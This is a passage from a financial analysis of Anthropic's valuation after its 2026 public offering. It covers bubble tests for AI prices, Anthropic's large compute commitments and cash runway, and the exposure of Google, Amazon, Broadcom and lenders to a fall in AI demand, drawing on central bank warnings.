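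His cash-flow assumption is harder to meet than his margin assumption. If compute takes 50 to 60 per cent of revenue and 30 to 35 per cent becomes free cash flow, only 10 to 15 per cent remains for staff, marketing, taxes and everything else. In the third quarter Anthropic's other operating costs were 45 per cent of revenue, or about a third without the donation charge. To bring them down to 10 to 15 per cent, revenue would have to grow several times faster than payroll for years.

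Rolfes also tried to correct for circularity. He estimated that related-party revenue from Google and Amazon might be 15 to 30 per cent of Anthropic's total. After deducting that revenue and the cloud providers' fees, he estimated that investors were paying 28 to 39 times revenue in May, rather than 21. Based on the prospectus, the correction should be smaller. Most sales through the cloud marketplaces go to outside customers, so only the fees need to be deducted, which raises the multiple to about 22. If Google and Amazon themselves bought another 10 per cent of Anthropic's output (a hypothetical figure), deducting that too would raise the multiple to about 25.

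Between the May funding round and the public offering, Anthropic's value rose by about 55 per cent and its run-rate revenue by about 70 per cent. By Rolfes's method, the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering required revenue of roughly $535 billion to $700 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow by about 58 to 68 per cent a year from $80 billion in October 2026 to reach that range, close to the growth the May price had required. Buyers at the offering were therefore counting on much the same growth rate as buyers in May, but from a larger company. By 4 December, however, Anthropic's value had more than doubled since May to about $2.2 trillion, well above the top of Rolfes's optimistic range. That range may be too low, since he acknowledged that treating 2030 as the end of fast growth is conservative.

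### Whether AI prices as a whole show a bubble

Anthropic's price alone is not enough to judge AI valuations. Wang and Chen propose a set of methods for the whole industry, which they divide into layers such as chips, data centres, AI developers and applications. Because estimates of a company's worth are so uncertain, Wang and Chen supplement these estimates with tests that use only price movements.

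One family of tests, known as SADF and GSADF, checks whether a price rises faster the higher it gets. In simplified form, the tests fit this equation to the data:

change in price = α + β × previous price + noise

If β is zero, the price level doesn't affect the next change. If β is 0.1 and α is zero, a price of $100 tends to rise by $10 and a price of $200 by $20, and the process is called "explosive". The tests estimate β over many periods to date the start and end of each explosive episode. Another method, LPPL, tests for growth that keeps accelerating, such as a price that doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with increasingly frequent swings.

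A healthy company's price can also be explosive if its sales grow explosively. Wang and Chen therefore recommend also running the tests on ratios such as price to sales. Anthropic's ratio was 27 in February, then 13, 21 and 19 by the public offering, and 27 again in early December. That doesn't look explosive, although a handful of prices is far too few for a proper test.

Their framework also measures hype, using news coverage and internet searches, and tests whether data centres can pay for themselves. Revenue has to cover the yearly cost of replacing the equipment, the running costs and a return on the money invested. Suppose a $40 billion data centre lasts five years, costs $3 billion a year to run and has to return 10 per cent a year on the investment. Each year it needs $8 billion for replacement, $3 billion for running costs and $4 billion for the return, a total of $15 billion in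 revenue. If it becomes obsolete after three years, it needs more than $20 billion a year.

Wang and Chen don't run any of these tests. They review other people's evidence up to May 2026 and conclude that AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They weigh results such as Nvidia's $75.2 billion of data-centre revenue in a single quarter against the scale of the build-out, which Goldman Sachs estimated at about $765 billion in 2026, and the difficulty many businesses have in turning AI trials into profit. They see the greatest risk in private AI developers, speculative data-centre projects and applications with thin profits.

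This is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and part of it is out of date for Anthropic. One reason given for suspecting private developers was that outsiders couldn't see their margins, computing commitments or dealings with related companies. Anthropic has since disclosed much about its margins and computing commitments in its prospectus, but less about its dealings with related companies.

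Wang and Chen also propose a test for circularity, which nobody seems to have run. They expect the risk of a bubble to rise when companies justify their AI spending by pointing to customers whose revenue depends on other companies' AI spending. Testing this would require mapping who pays whom across the industry, and Google's and Amazon's accounts don't give enough detail to do that for Anthropic.

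The historical evidence they cite is less alarming than the word "bubble" suggests. Greenwood and colleagues found in 2019 that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower the average return. For example, shares with a 60 per cent chance of gaining half their value and a 40 per cent chance of losing half have an average return of 10 per cent, so an investor could reasonably buy them despite the risk of a crash.

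## Who loses if demand for AI falls short

Anthropic's shareholders would lose first, and investors other than Google and Amazon own about 72 per cent of the shares. Google and Amazon would lose money on their stakes and, if Anthropic were in serious trouble, on their cloud contracts too. Outside lenders have financed some of the chips and buildings that Anthropic rents, but Google and Broadcom have promised to cover much of what those lenders might lose. By a rough estimate, Anthropic could keep paying its suppliers for about two years even if its revenue immediately fell by 30 per cent, and for longer with the money from its public offering.

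### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had signed commitments worth $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and it must pay much of that regardless of how many people use Claude. The amounts in this table come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The averages assume payments are spread evenly within each period.

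| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

Another amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). On top of the $895.4 billion, Anthropic expected to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed price, which presumably include its later TPU purchases.

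Customers have promised Anthropic far less. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reports, and much of its revenue is under contracts that customers can reduce or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted to buy $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, which is less than two months' worth of the $69.8 billion.

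Many sound businesses have this mismatch. A supermarket signs a long lease even though its shoppers have made no commitment, and it survives because they keep coming back. Anthropic's case is unusual because its commitments are so large, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and because there is little experience of how loyal AI customers are. Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. These contracts make its revenue steadier, but it earns less for the same usage.

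Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so it would expect growth to fall short of the plan only about one time in ten. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on Anthropic's own forecasts, and a one-in-ten risk is still large when the bill is $895 billion. Anthropic also signed most of its big contracts after he said this.

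### Which commitments Anthropic could escape

Anthropic can leave its main Google and Amazon contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. Sean notes that the Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their main agreement on 90 days' notice.

$213.8 billion of the commitments, or 24 per cent, come from contracts that one side can still end or that depend on conditions not yet met. These conditions include the supplier borrowing money, finding a site and getting regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of this $213.8 billion falls due in the first year, so Anthropic has little room to cut its bills quickly.

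The conditions could still help Anthropic in a slump. If investors lost confidence in AI, Anthropic's weaker suppliers would struggle to borrow, and some would never build the capacity it had ordered. Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for that capacity. The loss would fall on the developers that had already spent money on the projects, and on their lenders.

### How long Anthropic's money would last

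At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines, for a total of $146.7 billion. Sean points out that this is 2.1 times what it owes in the following year. The comparison is correct, but it makes Anthropic's finances look stronger than they are, because the bills are much larger from late 2027 to 2030.

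A simple stress test can cover the later years as well. It assumes that:

- Anthropic pays according to the schedule above, and these payments cover all its computing.
- Its other cash costs stay at the third-quarter rate, about $18 billion a year. (This leaves out share-based pay and the non-cash charge for donations.)
- It signs no new contracts, raises no new money and rents none of its capacity to others.
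- Revenue either stays at the third-quarter level or immediately falls by 30 per cent and stays there.

| | Revenue stays level | Revenue falls by 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $67.8 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Shortfall in the year to September 2027 | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Shortfall per year from then until the end of 2030 | $66 billion | $87 billion |
| Cash and credit run out | August 2029 | December 2028 |
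| The same, with the money from the listing | after 2030 | April 2030 |

The last row adds the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic raised in November from the public offering and the private sale to its suppliers. With that money, Anthropic would have about $28 billion left at the end of 2030 if its revenue stayed flat. Its average payments fall sharply after that, but the actual payments would probably stay high for the first few years because the Google and Microsoft contracts run until 2033.

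The result depends on which contracts Anthropic might escape. If all the conditional commitments disappeared, the money in the 30 per cent case would last about nine months longer, assuming those commitments were spread over the later years in the same way as the rest. Amazon's remaining $15 billion and Broadcom's $42 billion of notes could add as much as eight months more, during which Anthropic would be paying its suppliers with their own money or credit. The estimate leaves out Google's last $10 billion, which depends on Anthropic's revenue.

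Anthropic could pay these bills without extraordinary growth. From October 2027 it needs about $134 billion of revenue a year, twice its third-quarter rate and 68 per cent above its estimated run-rate revenue in October 2026. One year of the growth needed to justify the offering price would be roughly enough, if Anthropic ordered nothing more and kept its other costs level. Anthropic could therefore still pay its suppliers even if its shareholders lost a lot of money.

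### What Google and Amazon would lose

A fall in demand would affect Google and Amazon in stages. Anthropic's share price would drop first, perhaps within days. Their cloud revenue would fall later, because Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments even if it stopped using the machines. Google and Amazon would lose those payments only if Anthropic ran out of money or persuaded them to accept less.

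| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested in Anthropic | about $33 billion | $18 billion |
| Loss in value if the shares fell from $120 to $60 | about $105 billion | about $210 billion |
| Average minimum cloud payments per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the backlog | 21 per cent | 19 per cent |

(Amazon's loss in value includes the shares it can still get by converting its notes.)

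Most of the loss in share value, which looks like the worst loss, would reverse gains that Google and Amazon had never received in cash. If Anthropic's shares became worthless, Google would lose $33 billion of its own money and Amazon $18 billion. But if the shares halved within one quarter, Alphabet could still report a net loss of tens of billions of dollars while its search and cloud businesses were doing well.

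The cloud contracts matter more in the long run. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google equal about 13 per cent of Google Cloud's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and its minimum payments to Amazon equal about 6 per cent of AWS's. If Anthropic went bankrupt, both companies could claim what it owed them, but they would be left with data centres full of chips they had bought expecting Anthropic to use them.

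### Google's guarantees to landlords

By July 2026, Google had also guaranteed up to $44 billion of other companies' lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026).

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $1 billion to build a data centre and rent it to a young AI company for ten years at $150 million a year. The bank worries that the tenant won't last that long, so Google guarantees the rent and the bank lends the money. If the tenant stops paying after three years, Google owes the remaining seven years' rent, which is $1.05 billion, less anything a new tenant pays.

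Dina explains that Google guarantees tenants' leases to sell TPUs. The guarantee lets a tenant that couldn't otherwise get a building lease one and fill it with Google's chips rather than Nvidia's. Google pays nothing unless the tenant defaults, so it can build up $44 billion of guarantees without adding that amount to its debt.

The $44 billion is a maximum and covers several tenants. Some of the guarantees protect lenders if Anthropic or its partner Fluidstack fails to pay, but Google hasn't published Anthropic's share. Google would have to pay that share when its Anthropic stake and cloud contract were also losing value. The maximum is larger than the $33 billion Google paid for its Anthropic shares, so an investor who looks only at the stake could miss more than half of the possible loss.

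### Who lent the money for Anthropic's TPUs

Another arrangement puts most of the risk on Broadcom. A company set up for the purpose used about $35 billion of borrowed money to buy TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which pieced the arrangement together from filings by Google, Broadcom, the investment firm Apollo and Apollo's insurance company, Athene. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced the financing together.

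No complete list of the lenders is public. The filings suggest that Apollo and Athene hold some of the debt, either directly or through funds. Athene sells annuities, which pay people an income in retirement, so part of the money for Anthropic's chips may come from pension savings.

If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the company that owns the TPUs would probably default on its loans. Broadcom would have to cover up to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose whatever part of the other $6 billion or so they couldn't recover by selling the chips or leasing them to someone else. Lenders are therefore exposed mainly to Broadcom, a large and profitable company, and only indirectly to Anthropic. The $63 billion financing that banks and Blackstone agreed in October has a similar structure, but Broadcom supports only part of the equipment's value in that deal.

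Smaller companies have less protection. In July a subsidiary of TeraWulf leased a data centre in Kentucky to Anthropic for 20 years. The building will outlast several generations of chips. If Anthropic left early, TeraWulf would need a new tenant for about 400 megawatts of capacity. Google could easily absorb such a loss, but it could be a serious problem for TeraWulf.

### What central banks have warned about

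The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that this ties more of the financial system together, so that trouble in one part is more likely to spread.

The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies have debts and other commitments of slightly more than $4 trillion. The total includes bonds, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to Hart (2026), in *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*. It is what the companies might have to pay, and most of the money would buy buildings, chips and services that have some value even in a slump. Hannon (2026), in *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, reported the Bank's warning that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered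 their expectations of AI revenue.

Hart also reports the Bank's view that the risk is hard to trace because one company can finance a project, supply it with equipment and buy its services. Google, for example, may have sold the chips in a data centre, guaranteed the rent and bought shares in the tenant. A bank that lends to the project may not know how many other promises depend on the same tenant.

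The US Federal Reserve had reached a similar view two weeks earlier. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that seven companies had $3 trillion of AI commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. They also had more than $800 billion of ordinary debt, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The total is close to the Bank of England's $4 trillion, although the two central banks may not have counted the same companies.

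The Federal Reserve also found that the largest US banks had nearly $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing AI computing. That figure covers big technology companies and electricity suppliers as well as data-centre developers, so much of it is probably safe even if demand for AI falls short.

The Federal Reserve saw both an advantage and a danger in circular financing. Large companies that invest in smaller ones and guarantee their debts may absorb the losses in a downturn and so protect the rest of the financial system. But they could also lose far more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest, according to Now Finance's *聯儲局調查* (2026). Both points apply to Google's guarantees, which protect the landlord's bank by moving the risk to Google.

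Chip designers also take on risk by guaranteeing the resale value of their chips. If a lender accepts $100 million of chips as security, the designer might promise that they will still fetch $40 million in three years. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026) says the Federal Reserve considers such guarantees common. The guarantees are most likely to cost the designer money in a slump, when it is also selling fewer new chips.

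Neither central bank reported that a crisis had begun. The Bank of England said in November that effects on wider markets had been limited, even though Nasdaq-listed companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week that month. Prices later partly recovered.

### One way a crash could happen

Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, describes five scenarios for the AI industry in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). In his judgement, the two most likely are a "Commoditization Crash" and a market dominated by companies that already own paid-off chips, each with a probability of 25 per cent.

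The crash starts when models that anyone can download become good enough for most routine work, and businesses send each task to the cheapest model that can do it. Anthropic and other developers of premium models have to cut their prices. Data centres planned around the old prices then earn too little to repay their cost. Cross-investments, long contracts and guarantees spread the losses from one company to the next, much as loans to customers did after the telecoms boom.

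Matsuoka also calculates how fast demand has to grow to prevent this. Under announced plans, computing capacity grows about 2.6-fold by 2029, or roughly 38 per cent a year. Meanwhile, better software lets the same chips produce more tokens. If each token needs 30 per cent less capacity every year, the number of tokens that customers pay for has to grow by this factor:

1.38 ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 2.0

Paid usage has to roughly double every year for four years. If efficiency improves by only 15 per cent a year, usage has to grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year instead. Efficiency gains therefore make the data centres harder to fill, unless lower costs attract enough new use.

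If competition lowers premium prices, chips bought in 2028 and 2029 are the most at risk. If memory is still scarce, their owners would need to sell 21 to 38 per cent of their tokens at premium prices to break even, and Matsuoka considers 10 to 20 per cent plausible. Chips bought in 2027 break even in all his cases. Much of Anthropic's new capacity from Google and Broadcom starts in 2027, but its additional TPU purchases run from 2028 to 2031, which includes the two years most at risk.

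Evidence from the autumn of 2026 doesn't fit the crash scenario well. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew by an estimated 23 per cent in the three months to October, a pace that would more than double it in a year. But Anthropic is one company, and it may have taken some of that business from rivals. Matsuoka said it would take two more quarters of data to confirm the change in customers' behaviour that his more pessimistic case depends on.

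### What could limit the losses

The listing nearly doubled Anthropic's cash reserves, but they protect the company only if it doesn't commit the money to more computing. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more capacity, and its reported commitments grew by $5.5 billion between the two November amendments alone.

Suppliers could also rent Anthropic's capacity to someone else. According to Matsuoka, SpaceX has also signed Google and the start-up Reflection AI as tenants. If Google had to rent out Anthropic's capacity at half the contracted price, it would lose about $8 billion a year, which is less than the $11.1 billion of operating profit Google Cloud made in the third quarter alone.

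The chance of finding new tenants would depend on why Anthropic was in trouble. If customers had left Claude for a better model, that model's developer would need more chips, and Google could rent out the ones Anthropic no longer needed or use them for Gemini. If businesses had lost interest in AI, or needed far less computing for the same work, many owners would be looking for tenants at once and rents would fall. TPUs and Trainium chips might be harder to rent out than Nvidia's, because fewer developers have software that runs on them.

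Google and Amazon could probably absorb even a total loss on Anthropic. If Google lost the whole $33 billion it had invested and had to pay all $44 billion of its guarantees, the $77 billion total would equal about seven months of Alphabet's profit, excluding investment gains. Amazon's $18 billion investment is less than Amazon earns in a quarter, also excluding investment gains.

These comparisons assume that the rest of each company keeps earning as before. A general fall in demand for AI would also hurt the companies' other cloud customers and leave the companies with expensive data centres to fill. Amazon would be especially exposed because it could also lose money on OpenAI.
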